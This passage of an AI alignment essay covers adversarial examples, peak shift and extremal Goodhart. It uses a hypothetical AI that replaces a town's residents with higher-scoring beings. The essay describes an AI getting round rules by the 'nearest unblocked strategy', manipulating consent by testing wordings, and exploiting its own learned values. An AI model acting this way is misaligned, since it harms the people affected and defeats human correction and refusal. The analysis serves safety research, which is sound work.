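The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and cats represent several categories. People chose the version that the networks favoured about 54% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The last comparison is the most informative because both versions had changes designed to mislead, so people couldn't get the predicted answer just by choosing the cleaner picture.

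These changes do affect people, but far less than they affect networks. A change like this can make a network confidently label an elephant a clock. It can also influence which of two nearly identical elephant pictures people pick as slightly more clock-like, but they still know that it shows an elephant. Veerabadran and colleagues describe each altered picture as containing a strong signal of what it really shows and a weak signal of the false category. Both people and networks detect the weak signal, but it regularly outweighs the strong one only in networks. They also found that networks that rely more on shape better predict how people respond. This fits the common view that people recognise things mainly by shape, while networks depend heavily on texture.

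Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo obtained much larger effects in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023). Small changes designed using ordinary networks hardly affected people's judgements of what a picture showed. But changes of the same size strongly disrupted those judgements when the researchers designed them using robustly trained networks, and could steer people towards a category the researchers had chosen. People were almost as sensitive to these changes as the robust networks were. The changes were small when totalled across all the pixels, but a small total can still add visible traces of a new object if the changes are in the right places.

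Robust training makes a network's extreme inputs make more sense to people, but it also makes the network a better tool for finding inputs that mislead them. Earlier researchers had concluded that human vision was stable against small changes partly because their networks led them to test the wrong changes. We should therefore be careful about calling any recogniser safe just because one kind of search has failed to fool it.

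There is also a theoretical reason to expect people to have adversarial examples. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier with a very large number of inputs will have them if it sometimes makes mistakes on noisy or naturally varying images, as people do. The argument doesn't imply that people and machines have the same adversarial examples, or that people's are easy to find.

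Researchers have also tested whether people can guess how a machine will label a strange image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that they often can. One of their experiments used an attack that made a network label a daisy a jaguar by changing as little as 2% of the image's pixels, near its border. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak, and fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers. They think people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Either way, someone who guesses that a machine will label a daisy a jaguar hasn't mistaken the daisy for one, so these experiments reveal little about how people themselves respond to extreme inputs.

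### Does thinking help?

The evidence that people resist altered images because they have time to look properly is fairly weak. If that were the reason, longer viewing should eliminate the errors. But when Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the choice between cats and dogs without a time limit, using the larger changes, people still got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the pictures with the upside-down pattern. The researchers suspect that the larger changes partly hid useful details, such as the shape of an ear. If so, looking longer would not recover them.

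Thinking can also replace one exaggerated response with another. Lee and colleagues showed students coloured rectangles and asked them to predict whether each would lead to a hypothetical electric shock. One blue-green colour usually led to a shock, and another, a few steps greener or bluer, never did. The students then rated the chance of a shock for 21 colours from green to blue. The researchers analysed data from 157 students, after excluding those who, for example, were colour-blind or hadn't learned the task.

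Unlike Hanson's pigeons, the students as a whole showed less peak shift when the two colours were closer together. The overall result combined two groups of 69 students who responded in different ways, plus 19 students who seemed to be guessing. One group judged by similarity. Their ratings peaked about half a step beyond the shock colour after the easiest training and slightly on the other side of it after the hardest. The other group seemed to follow a rule such as "the bluer the colour, the more likely the shock". Their ratings rose away from the safe colour and never fell, so they expected a shock from the most extreme blue at least as much as from the colour that had come with one.

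By contrast, *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (2018) notes that peak shift appears under conditions that make it hard to use rules. The two findings are compatible if peak shift depends on which rule a person uses. The rule "the bluer, the more likely" has no upper limit, like the herring gulls' preference for bigger eggs, whereas the rule "only this exact colour" would have prevented the shift. The students had no reason to prefer either rule, since they knew nothing about why the colour was supposed to cause a shock.

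In everyday life, people usually have more to go on than an image. Someone who sees a baby with eyes twice the normal size may find it cute for a moment and then worry that the child is ill, because they know what eyes are for and how large they grow. They can also pick the baby up or ask its mother. An image that a computer has optimized to fool the eye doesn't feel warm or cry as a baby does.

Suppose one fake in ten would pass as a baby by its looks, one in ten by its weight and one in ten by its movements. If these chances were independent, only one fake in a thousand would pass all three tests. A search could still find that one, and the maker of Seiffert's doll had already matched a baby's looks and weight. But the search gets harder with each added kind of evidence, especially if the carer keeps checking and the fake has to respond.

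### What this does to the disanalogy

A language model's concept of a person is learned, but so were the finches' preference and the pigeons' response to green. Care attached to a learned concept could therefore still have extreme inputs, and the disanalogy depends on its other claim, that the concept is rich. A model that checks a stranger's story of suffering against what it knows about hospitals, money and families should be harder to fool than one that responds to the tone of a letter, just as a person is harder to fool than a gull. This protects the model only to the extent that it uses that knowledge when deciding whom to help.

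Peak shift adds the worry that an input preferred over the trained one can be found without a powerful search. Researchers needed such searches to find the pictures that drove the monkeys' neurons, but Hanson found the pigeons' favourite colour by trying a handful of nearby wavelengths. The pigeons' preference shifted because their training was one-sided, with the only colour to avoid on the yellow side of the rewarded one.

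Developers could create a similar imbalance if they taught a model to care about real people but not about fictional characters. If every unrewarded example were vivid and dramatic, the model might respond most strongly to people whose messages were unusually flat and full of routine detail. A real person who described her troubles like a novelist would then get less concern than she should, even though nobody had tried to fool the model. Nobody seems to have tested language models for this effect. The pigeon experiment suggests a remedy, since unrewarded colours on both sides of 550 nm would have pushed the peak in opposite directions. Developers could likewise include unrewarded examples in which fictional characters write flat, routine messages.

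## Whether a caring system would seek out its own extreme inputs

An AI's own planning might lead it to extreme inputs to its concept of a person. A 2022 dispute about this began with computer-generated faces.

### Faces and noses

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questioned Yudkowsky's view that human value is fragile, in the sense that leaving a single component out of an AI's values could ruin the future. Without boredom, for example, the AI might repeat one otherwise perfect moment forever. Grace answered that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face with no nose hardly looks like a face, yet networks trained on photographs still generate faces with noses. She showed eight unselected faces from the computer-generated portrait website This Person Does Not Exist. She had once seen a face made of neon green goo, but guessed that developers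 could make such failures very rare.

Grace wrote that a child drawing a face from memory forgets the nose, and an adult writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. A network that learns from many examples makes smaller errors, and Grace couldn't describe a small error in an AI's values that would be a catastrophe.

Soares replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". The website's portraits come from a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. It is trained alongside a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell those pictures from real photographs, and the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the website needs only the generator, which turns each new set of random numbers into a fairly typical face. Soares was asking what would happen if someone instead kept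 the discriminator and searched for the picture it scored highest.

Several commenters objected that nobody uses face generators that way. One of them set all of a generator's random numbers to zero, which selects the most typical face it can make, and got an ordinary-looking person. Others answered that an agent pursuing a goal doesn't want a typical result. The essay to which a language model assigns the highest probability is a single word, or the same word repeated if you correct for length. Anyone who wants an excellent essay needs a way to judge quality that still works on essays nobody has written before.

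Ege Erdil, another critic of Grace's essay, pointed out that she had assessed the network on the task it was trained on. A generator that fails once in a million pictures is good enough, because a bad picture does almost no harm and shows its developers what to fix. Good average performance is much less reassuring when a single mistake could be catastrophic. People can also judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, but they often can't tell whether a plan will turn out well.

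The experiments on image networks mostly support Soares's claim about what a search would find, although robustly trained classifiers are a partial exception. Grace's critics mostly accepted that networks can learn complicated categories without leaving out an obvious part, but disagreed with her about whether an AI that cares about people would work more like the generator or the search.

### How hard to push a good score

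The two procedures are ends of a scale. Suppose that x measures how closely an AI looks after somebody, compared with the usual amount, and that ordinary cases follow a standard normal distribution, so that most lie between −2 and 2. The AI has learned that more care is better, and its score is simply x. The true value to the person is

true value = x − x³/27

so extra care helps at first and then starts to smother. (The formula makes no sense for x far below zero, but a search for high scores never goes there.) The AI chooses the option that maximizes

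log-probability + k × score

where the log-probability is higher for more ordinary options and k is the weight on the score. For a standard normal distribution, the log-probability is −x²/2 plus a constant, so the AI is maximizing −x²/2 + kx, and it picks x = k.

| k | Score of the chosen option | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5.2 | 5.2 | about 0 |
| 10 | 10 | about −27 |

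Over ordinary cases, the score and the true value correlate at 0.995, so few tests on such cases would reveal a problem. Optimizing the score harder makes people better off up to k = 3 and worse off beyond that, though the score keeps rising.

The most typical face corresponds to k = 0, and Soares's face to a very large k. Some image generators and planning systems combine a model of what is typical with a judge, much as the formula does. According to one participant in the dispute, giving the judge more weight in such a planner produces plans that score higher but become less realistic.

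It also matters where the options come from. An AI that picked the best of a thousand ordinary cases would end up close to x = 3, where the true value peaks. It would have to look through roughly 10²³ ordinary cases to find one at x = 10, but an AI that can design its own options could create one directly.

A system can limit the damage by choosing at random from the best 1% of ordinary options. Alignment researchers call such a system a quantilizer. In this example, its choices have an average true value of about 1.9, nearly the maximum, and it doesn't need a k. One objection is that people do try to build ruthless optimizers, so building one could be among the best 1% of human actions. Another is that staying close to the ordinary sacrifices quality. A future without disease would be very unusual by present standards, and an AI that stuck to familiar plans might never get there.

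### Small errors and extreme searches

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people optimize for it. The table shows a version called extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that holds across ordinary cases breaks down at the extremes. In informal notes, Carlsmith treats extremal Goodhart as the main theoretical reason to believe in value fragility, which he defines as the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimizes very intensely will be worth little to the other. The reasoning isn't specific to AI and could apply equally to two people who each had the power to remake the universe.

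Carlsmith thinks the claim depends on how extreme the optimization is, and that the usual picture of an AI obsessed with paperclips hides this. Even mild optimization for paperclips leads to bad results by the standards of human values, because the two were never similar. But an AI with slightly odd concepts of helpfulness and honesty would behave much like one with the right concepts until something pushed it far from ordinary situations. He also thinks that the claim that every powerful agent will push that far is a substantive assumption, not a fact about intelligence. An AI might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and care little about the rest.

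*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* argues that people who make this argument should specify which of two claims they mean. The weaker claim is that for every error in an AI's goal, some amount of optimization is dangerous. The stronger claim is that a single amount of optimization is dangerous for every error. Only the weaker claim holds in the worked example. If the error were a hundred times smaller, the true value would be x − x³/2700, which falls below zero only after x = 52, and k = 10 would give people 9.6 instead of −27. Every error of this form is fatal at some k, but smaller errors require a larger k, so no single k is fatal for all of them.

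So Grace could be right that a small error is harmless in an AI of a given power, and Yudkowsky could be right that the same error is ruinous in a much more powerful one. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?* calls for a formal account of when this happens, partly because developers today align a model once and then deploy it without realigning it. The cubic in the example is invented, and nobody knows the corresponding curve for a real model's concept of a person.

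### A town with better residents

Suppose an AI looks after a remote town that can support only its current 10,000 residents. The AI can also design and build new beings. It scores each being by how well it fits a concept of a person that the AI learned from text, and an average resident scores 1. Beings of one design would score 3 because they would talk about their hopes, griefs and friendships more vividly than any resident does, though they would feel nothing. If the AI maximizes the total score, it can raise it from 10,000 to 30,000 by replacing every resident with one of these beings.

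This is a concrete form of Habryka's worry that an AI might take an exaggerated ideal of a human as its reference point. The AI knows exactly what the beings are made of and how they work, and they still fit its concept of a person. Unlike Lieutenant Short, it would not be surprised by anything it found on further inspection. The beings needn't look grotesque, and visitors to the new town might find them charming. One of the commenters who defended Grace thought that a realistic planner asked for a happy person would go wrong by producing something like a perfectly lifelike picture of a corpse.

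### Would the AI look for the design?

Alex Turner thinks that an AI that really cared about the residents would have no reason to look for its own extreme inputs. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, he imagines a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard.

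The boy who cares about evaluations has a motive to find whatever would fool his mother, and he will get better at it as he gets cleverer. To prevent this, she would have to correctly judge every plan he could think of. Turner is about 95% confident that developers won't manage to train a judge that can withstand an equally intelligent AI, and he advises them to abandon designs that need one.

The boy who cares about working hard has no such motive, because a plan that only seemed to involve hard work would get in the way of what he wants. On Turner's account, values are influences on decisions, built up by experience, and they guide the search for plans rather than being its target. A person who values sweets buys sweets; she doesn't look for the experience that would most excite the sweet-loving part of her brain. Her concept of a sweet can be imperfect, and her motives can be a patchwork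 of habits, without much effect on what she buys.

Turner also thinks that an agent able to reflect on its own thinking will avoid ideas that might corrupt its judgement. His example is a kind man who becomes abusive in one particular holiday home. If the man knows this, he will avoid the house. Similarly, an AI might predict that studying a plan designed to persuade it would end badly, and so decline, even though it would give the plan an enormous score if it studied it.

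The AI also doesn't have to compare every possible plan. In Turner's rough sketch of such an agent, it starts with a plan to do nothing, thinks of five changes at a time, and accepts an improvement when it finds one. Turner agrees that any agent that picks its highest-rated option will tend to pick one it has overrated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse, and that this gets worse as the number of options grows. But with few options the effect is only slight, as when someone in a bad mood chooses among three research projects.

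In the town, this argument rules out one way the replacement could come about. An AI that cared about the residents would spend its time on the clinic and the water supply, not on working out what else might count as a resident. But the replacement could still come about if some lonely residents asked for companions and the AI came across the 3-point design while working on that request. Without looking for a way to fool itself, the AI would have found something that, as far as it could tell, was three times as much of a person as anyone in town.

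### Diamonds and "Liemonds"

The forum discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* covered this point in detail, starting from a doubt much like Turner's. The writer thought that if part of an AI is trying to break the AI's own safety properties, its designers have already made a serious mistake, and questioned why they should plan for that case.

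One participant answered that the planner is the part to worry about. Many agents have a component that predicts the results of possible actions and another that scores those results, and the planner searches for actions whose results score highly. If some bad results happen to get very high scores, the planner will tend to find them. The participant said this worry didn't apply to language models because they don't have a planner. That is less reassuring now that developers train them to carry out long tasks as agents.

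The opponent in the discussion took Turner's side. Their example was an AI that makes diamonds, and "Liemonds" meant things that the AI's concept would count as diamonds but its makers would not. The opponent asked why the AI would ever think of making Liemonds. It had succeeded in training by making diamonds, so it would have strong habits of thought about geology and synthesis but none about loopholes in its own concept.

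The defender of the planner argument proposed a way for such habits to survive. Suppose that in training the AI occasionally finds a loophole. People mark the result as bad, and the correction changes the component that scores results, so that loophole closes. But the correction may never reach the component that suggested trying something odd, and that component was rewarded each time until the loophole closed. The AI would then enter the real world, where there are new loopholes, with a habit of trying odd things. The opponent thought the habit would weaken during training, because making real diamonds was rewarded much more steadily.

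Neither had an experiment to settle the question, and the answer may well depend on the AI's design. But the defender also made a point that is harder to rebut. Such inputs are adversarial only from the point of view of the people who trained the AI, and the AI itself would see nothing wrong with them.

That remark separates two mistakes that Turner's argument treats alike. An AI that wants a million dollars could hack its own memory so that it believes it has the money. If it cares about the world and not just its own beliefs, it will reject this plan, because it can foresee that it would still lack the money. Suppose instead that it could print counterfeit notes, which never appeared in its training. Whether it objects depends on whether its concept of money includes forgeries. If the concept does include them, reflection won't reveal the mistake, because the AI would be reflecting with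 that same concept. Replacing the town is more like forgery than memory hacking.

An AI can avoid this problem if it treats its own score as evidence about something else. Turner quotes Vivek Hebbar, who suggested that an agent can believe its own judgement has adversarial examples if its allegiance is to some idealized version of its values. Such an AI might notice that the design scores three times as high as any person it has met, and take this as a sign that its concept has failed. Turner's essay also mentions a statistical remedy of this kind, which is to be more sceptical of very high estimates. This remedy depends on how well the AI estimates its own possible error, and a wide enough search will find the mistakes in that estimate too.

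### If the planner is an adversary anyway

Millidge is less hopeful than Turner that an AI would avoid searching for its own extreme inputs, but he expects better results if it does search. In *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), he argues that nobody could write down in advance a function that correctly values every state of the world. Even for a machine built only to make paperclips, the programmers would have to know how a future superintelligence represents a paperclip. A capable AI will therefore have to learn what to value from examples, and what it learns will have flaws.

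Millidge writes that a planner working with an imperfect reward model "effectively acts as an adversary" to it. It is often easier to push the model into strange situations where it wrongly predicts a high reward than to solve the actual problem. Engineers already see this problem in systems that plan with learned models, and a common remedy is to penalize plans that stray too far from what the system did before. In the worked example, k plays this role.

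He then argues that the exploitation limits itself. If the planner succeeds in exploiting the reward model, the AI's actions will be overfitted to noise in that model, and he expects them to be incoherent rather than a steady pursuit of some alien goal. The AI therefore can't optimize beyond the limits of its learned values and still act coherently. He also expects values to generalize about as well as abilities do, since the same kind of network learns both.

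If the 3-point design were a fluke, this might save the town, because the next week the AI would find a different fluke that scored 4 and abandon the beings half built. But learned errors can be consistent. A reward model that has learned to favour long answers scores them higher every time, and a consistent bias towards vivid talkers would likewise keep the AI working towards the same target. The bias needn't make the AI worse at engineering, because an AI can be right about how to build something and wrong about whether the result is a person. Even a short period of incoherent action would be dangerous if the AI ran the water supply.

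Another of Millidge's points is more useful to the residents. If an AI learned its values from data, new data can correct them. Somebody could show the AI a few of the beings, explain that they aren't conscious, and change what it wants. This works only if the AI accepts the correction before the residents are replaced.

### Taking "human" apart

In the discussion that followed the exchange between Christiano and Soares, one commenter made a more pessimistic argument that doesn't depend on any mistake. The commenter granted that an AI might start out with a good concept of niceness and value it, but argued that niceness and human beings aren't basic features of reality. An AI that reflected on either would see that it breaks down into simpler parts. It could then rebuild those parts into something that satisfied its values at least as well and fitted its other aims better.

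In the town, the AI might conclude that it values the residents' conversation, memory, affection and joy. It could then design beings with more of each and no quarrels. In the commenter's own, more extreme example, the AI might extract everyone's state of mind at one moment and fill the universe with copies of it, frozen in bliss.

People have done something like this to animals. People who were fond of dogs bred pugs with flatter faces and larger eyes, and many of these pugs struggle to breathe. But people don't do this to everything they understand. A mother who studies neuroscience learns that her daughter consists of cells, habits and memories, and doesn't try to redesign her. Knowing what something is made of doesn't force anyone to value the parts separately, so the argument also needs the premise that the AI's care is attached to the parts, or that some other goal gives it a reason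 to rearrange them.

How likely a caring AI is to seek out extreme inputs depends on what kind of concept its care uses. If its care adds up separate features, as a herring gull's response to an egg does, then exaggerated features can draw a stronger response than a real person does, and reflection would only help the AI find them sooner. If the features count only when they belong to someone with a life of her own, then the features alone would draw no care. Research on language models doesn't settle which description fits them better.

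The same commenter allowed for an exception, in which an AI comes to care about humans as people care about their friends. The commenter thought this unlikely because that sort of care took thousands of years of trial and error, during which people who received bad care pushed back. A medieval peasant with unlimited power would probably make his loved ones miserable while trying to look after them. This makes it less clear that a better concept protects friends from each other's care, since they can also refuse it.

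### Motives about actions

Carlsmith would rather not have an AI try to produce the best possible town, because small errors could be ruinous under extreme optimization. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI that people could safely trust to optimize without limit. Carlsmith thinks building one may be much harder than making AIs that follow instructions safely.

For that purpose, the AI's most important motives are about its own actions. An honest accountant who finds an unlocked safe leaves the money there without working out what would happen to the world if she took it. She may be unsure whether borrowing a pen or making certain expense claims counts as theft, but she only needs to recognize that taking the money does. Similarly, an AI could have strange motives and concepts that no human shares and still be safe if it turned down every dangerous option it actually encountered.

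Suppose the AI in the town has a rule against killing residents or removing them from their homes. Its concepts of killing and removing have errors, but mass replacement is far from a borderline case, so the AI rejects the plan as soon as it comes up, however high the beings score. The flaws in its concept of a person matter much less here, because the AI uses the concept only to decide whom it must not harm, and no longer to decide what to produce as much of as possible. The residents are ordinary examples of people, so the rule covers them. At worst, the AI would also decline to harm the 3-point beings.

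The weakness, which Carlsmith acknowledges, is that an AI with some long-term goals may look for the "nearest unblocked strategy", the closest thing to the forbidden plan that its rules allow. If the AI still aimed for the 30,000 points, it could encourage the residents to have fewer children and give each vacant house to one of the beings. Within a century it would have replaced the whole town without killing or evicting anybody. If a new rule forbade discouraging births, the AI would look for another strategy. It would again be doing the kind of search that Carlsmith hoped to avoid, this time for extreme inputs to the rules.

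So a rule about actions is much safer in an AI that doesn't badly want what the rule forbids. Carlsmith agrees, and would mostly avoid giving AIs long-term goals beyond those that come with following instructions. He also concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict how an AI will apply its rules in a new situation. He thinks relying on such AIs once they are smarter than humans is extremely dangerous, and he wants that reliance to end quickly.

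Whether developers will build AIs this way depends partly on commercial pressures. Grace argues that if fully consistent pursuit of a goal tends to cause disasters, it will also cause smaller nuisances, and customers will pay for something less zealous. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…* makes a similar case. People will want AIs with duties and a limited range of actions, because even an AI with the right values could get its calculations wrong. An AI that cares only about the quality of its code should be no worse at writing code. However, the essay predicts that these pressures will weaken as AIs approach superintelligence, which is when extreme inputs would be easiest to reach.

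### Caring about these people

The AI in the town counts people as if they were interchangeable. Most human care for family and friends works differently. Few parents would swap their son for a cleverer and more cheerful boy, and Hibbard never considered replacing his wife with a doll and a tape recording. Suppose, then, that the AI cares about how life goes for each of the 10,000 residents who are alive now. Its total becomes

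total = welfare of resident 1 + welfare of resident 2 + … + welfare of resident 10,000

The beings don't appear in this sum, so their scores as people don't affect it. Replacing everyone would reduce the total to zero. The AI's concept of a person doesn't have to be perfect, because the AI no longer uses it to decide who should exist.

If Byrnes is right about goslings, imprinting shows that a crude signal can train an attachment to one individual. It is less clear whether anything in a language model's training does this. Developers reward the model for treating its current user well, whoever that is, which seems closer to caring about whoever fills a role than about a particular person. An AI that cared about "the residents" in this sense would care about the beings as soon as they moved in.

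Caring about particular people also leaves out those not yet born, so in a hundred years the sum would include hardly anyone living. If the AI adds each new generation to the sum, it has to decide who belongs to that generation, which again depends on its concept of a person.

The AI would also need to judge whether somebody is still the same person after a change, and "the same person" is a learned concept too. People change a good deal over their lives, so the AI can't rule out all change, and small steps are a good way to reach the concept's extremes. Suppose it accepts any treatment that leaves a resident 98% the same as she was the year before. After 50 years, only about 36% of her would remain, and the AI could have used each step to make her a little more like the 3-point design. Soares feared this kind of outcome for the fish he imagined helping.

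### Asking them first

The residents would presumably refuse if the AI asked to replace them, so an AI that never made such a change without their agreement would leave the town alone. Requiring agreement protects people better than caring about particular individuals does, because it also covers gradual changes, as long as the AI explains at the start where the changes will lead. It also requires less of the AI's concept of a person, because the AI needs to know whom to ask but doesn't have to work out what makes their lives worth keeping.

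A lot depends on whether the AI asks people or only predicts what they would say. Its prediction of what a person would agree to if she understood everything comes from its own model of her. An AI that searched for a version of her that said yes could probably find one, perhaps a version that had thought about it for a thousand years in carefully chosen company.

Real answers are harder to fake, but an AI can still search for a way to get the answer it wants. Suppose a resident would turn down the offer in 99 out of 100 wordings. If the AI asks her once, without choosing the wording for its effect, it has a 1% chance of a yes. If it first tests 300 wordings on an accurate model of her, it has about a 95% chance of finding one she would accept. The AI is then treating her agreement as another score to maximize, and her agreement protects her only if the AI wants to know her answer more than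 it wants a particular answer.

Turner's distinction between the two boys applies here too. An AI that cares about getting a yes will look for the words that produce one, whereas an AI that cares about what the resident wants will see that clever wording would keep it from finding out. The second AI may still misjudge her sometimes, but it isn't searching for those misjudgements, and she can correct it by saying no again the next day. Such corrections work only while residents have the power to enforce a refusal.
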